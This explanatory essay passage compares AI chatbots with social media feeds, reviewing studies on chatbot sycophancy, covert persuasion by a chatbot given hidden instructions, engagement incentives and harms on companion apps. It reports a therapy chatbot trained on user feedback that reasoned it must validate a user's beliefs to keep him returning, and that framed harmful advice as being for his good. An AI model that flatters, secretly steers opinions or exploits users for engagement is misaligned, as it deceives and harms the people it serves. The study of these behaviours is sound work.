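Whether the argument applies to these chatbots depends on how sycophancy is measured. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that one benchmark ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models, and another ranked it the least. The first mainly measured agreement with users' factual claims, and the second measured whether models flattered users' self-image.

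Human raters seem to be part of the cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. In another study it reviews, 11 models took the user's side in a moral dispute 48 per cent of the time, whichever side the user was on. So paid raters don't remove the problem, though they can't reward a chatbot for exploiting one user's weaknesses if it knows nothing about who is rating it.

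Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether sycophancy changes what people do. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. About 62 per cent of the chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82 per cent of whom had expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

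The likely reason is that a flattering adviser still provides information, and more than a third of the chatbot's arguments went against the user. A feed that drops every post from the other side leaves out such opposing arguments. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people's views neither converged nor diverged.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more support than opposition, with no upward trend since 2024. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, so companies competing for repeat use may gain little from more flattery. The test users of the GPT-4o update, by contrast, liked it. People may want more validation when they talk about a divorce than when they divide up money in an experiment.

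The evidence that chatbots are optimized for engagement is weaker. Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom complained that they end their answers with follow-up questions to "juice engagement", according to Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts*. OpenAI says its aim is to be helpful. A follow-up question can help the user or just prolong the conversation, so counting such questions won't show which purpose they serve.

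### Do small nudges add up?

Warnings about feeds often assume that many small influences, each too weak to notice, can add up to a large change in people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a similar assumption with a chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own app and recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

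For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

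| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. The 21-point figure was measured right after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

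The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income, which came up in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. In that group, 40 per cent of people never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

This study tests the effect of a few nudges over eight weeks, but it is only a weak test of what very many would do. Participants with the most openings had about one more persuasive conversation than those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. But even if the effect of each mention had added fully to the last, the extra conversation would have moved them by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this comparison to detect.

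In a separate test, Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present it favourably. The conversations moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently change opinions when people spend a whole conversation on the subject, so secrecy wasn't the main obstacle either.

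A feed doesn't have to wait for someone to mention politics, and it can show a heavy user hundreds of posts a day, so the experiment can't show that feeds are harmless. But it is a reason not to infer a large effect just because a machine has someone's attention every day for weeks. Anyone who infers this about feeds also needs to show how often the relevant posts appear and whether their effects last.

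The chatbot also didn't learn from its results. It followed fixed instructions, whereas the systems that Russell and Chollet described would try different messages and keep the ones that worked. It also argued against people's existing views, which rewarding a feed for engagement would do little to encourage. Participants noticed this and rated the covert chatbot as more biased. They were also less willing to keep using it, although they hadn't yet used it any less. A company that trained on continued use would probably train this behaviour out and be more likely to end up with a chatbot that agreed with everybody.

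### Feeds and chatbots compared

| Claim | Feeds | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy claim | Published formulas, and posts that users say they don't want | Meta's test with hearts, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o |
| Preference-change claim | Simulated feeds learned to change simulated users | Simulated users mostly kept their preferences, and the chatbot exploited them |
| Harm claim | Small average effects on politics, with large gaps in the evidence | Serious individual cases, but no good estimate of how common they are |

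A Florida lawsuit blames companion chatbots for a teenager's suicide, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of psychologically harmed users. We can't tell from those logs how often sycophancy causes harm, because they come only from people who were harmed. Williams and colleagues point out that some of the best-known cases occurred on companion apps that openly trained on user feedback. That fits their theory, but such apps may also attract people who were already lonely or unwell.

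The comparison between chatbots and recommender systems is weakest on financial incentives. Many chatbots charge a flat subscription, as Netflix does, so a user who talks for another hour brings in no extra revenue, and the company pays for the computing power behind each reply. But advertising would give companies the same incentive as a feed to keep users engaged, and The Washington Post reports that small companion-app companies openly pursue engagement. Users of popular companion apps spend almost five times as long in them each day as ChatGPT users do in ChatGPT.

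Companies also train chatbots to follow written principles, which have no close equivalent in a ranking formula. X can give a negative weight to posts that people are likely to report, but it can't express a requirement to be honest as a sum of predicted clicks and replies. OpenAI can reward replies that follow the Model Spec, and people outside the company can read the document and complain when ChatGPT breaks it. The rule against sycophancy didn't prevent the GPT-4o update, because other rewards outweighed it and no test enforced it, but it did make clear that the model wasn't supposed to flatter people.

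Chatbots also weaken one of Shah's objections to the recommender example, that feeds don't make plans in new situations. When Williams and colleagues had their trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying to Pedro, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". Ranking formulas don't produce reasoning like this. But the researchers had strongly prompted the model to explain its motives, and they warn that such text may not reflect how it produces the reply. The model wrote far more often that the harmful advice was for the user's own good.
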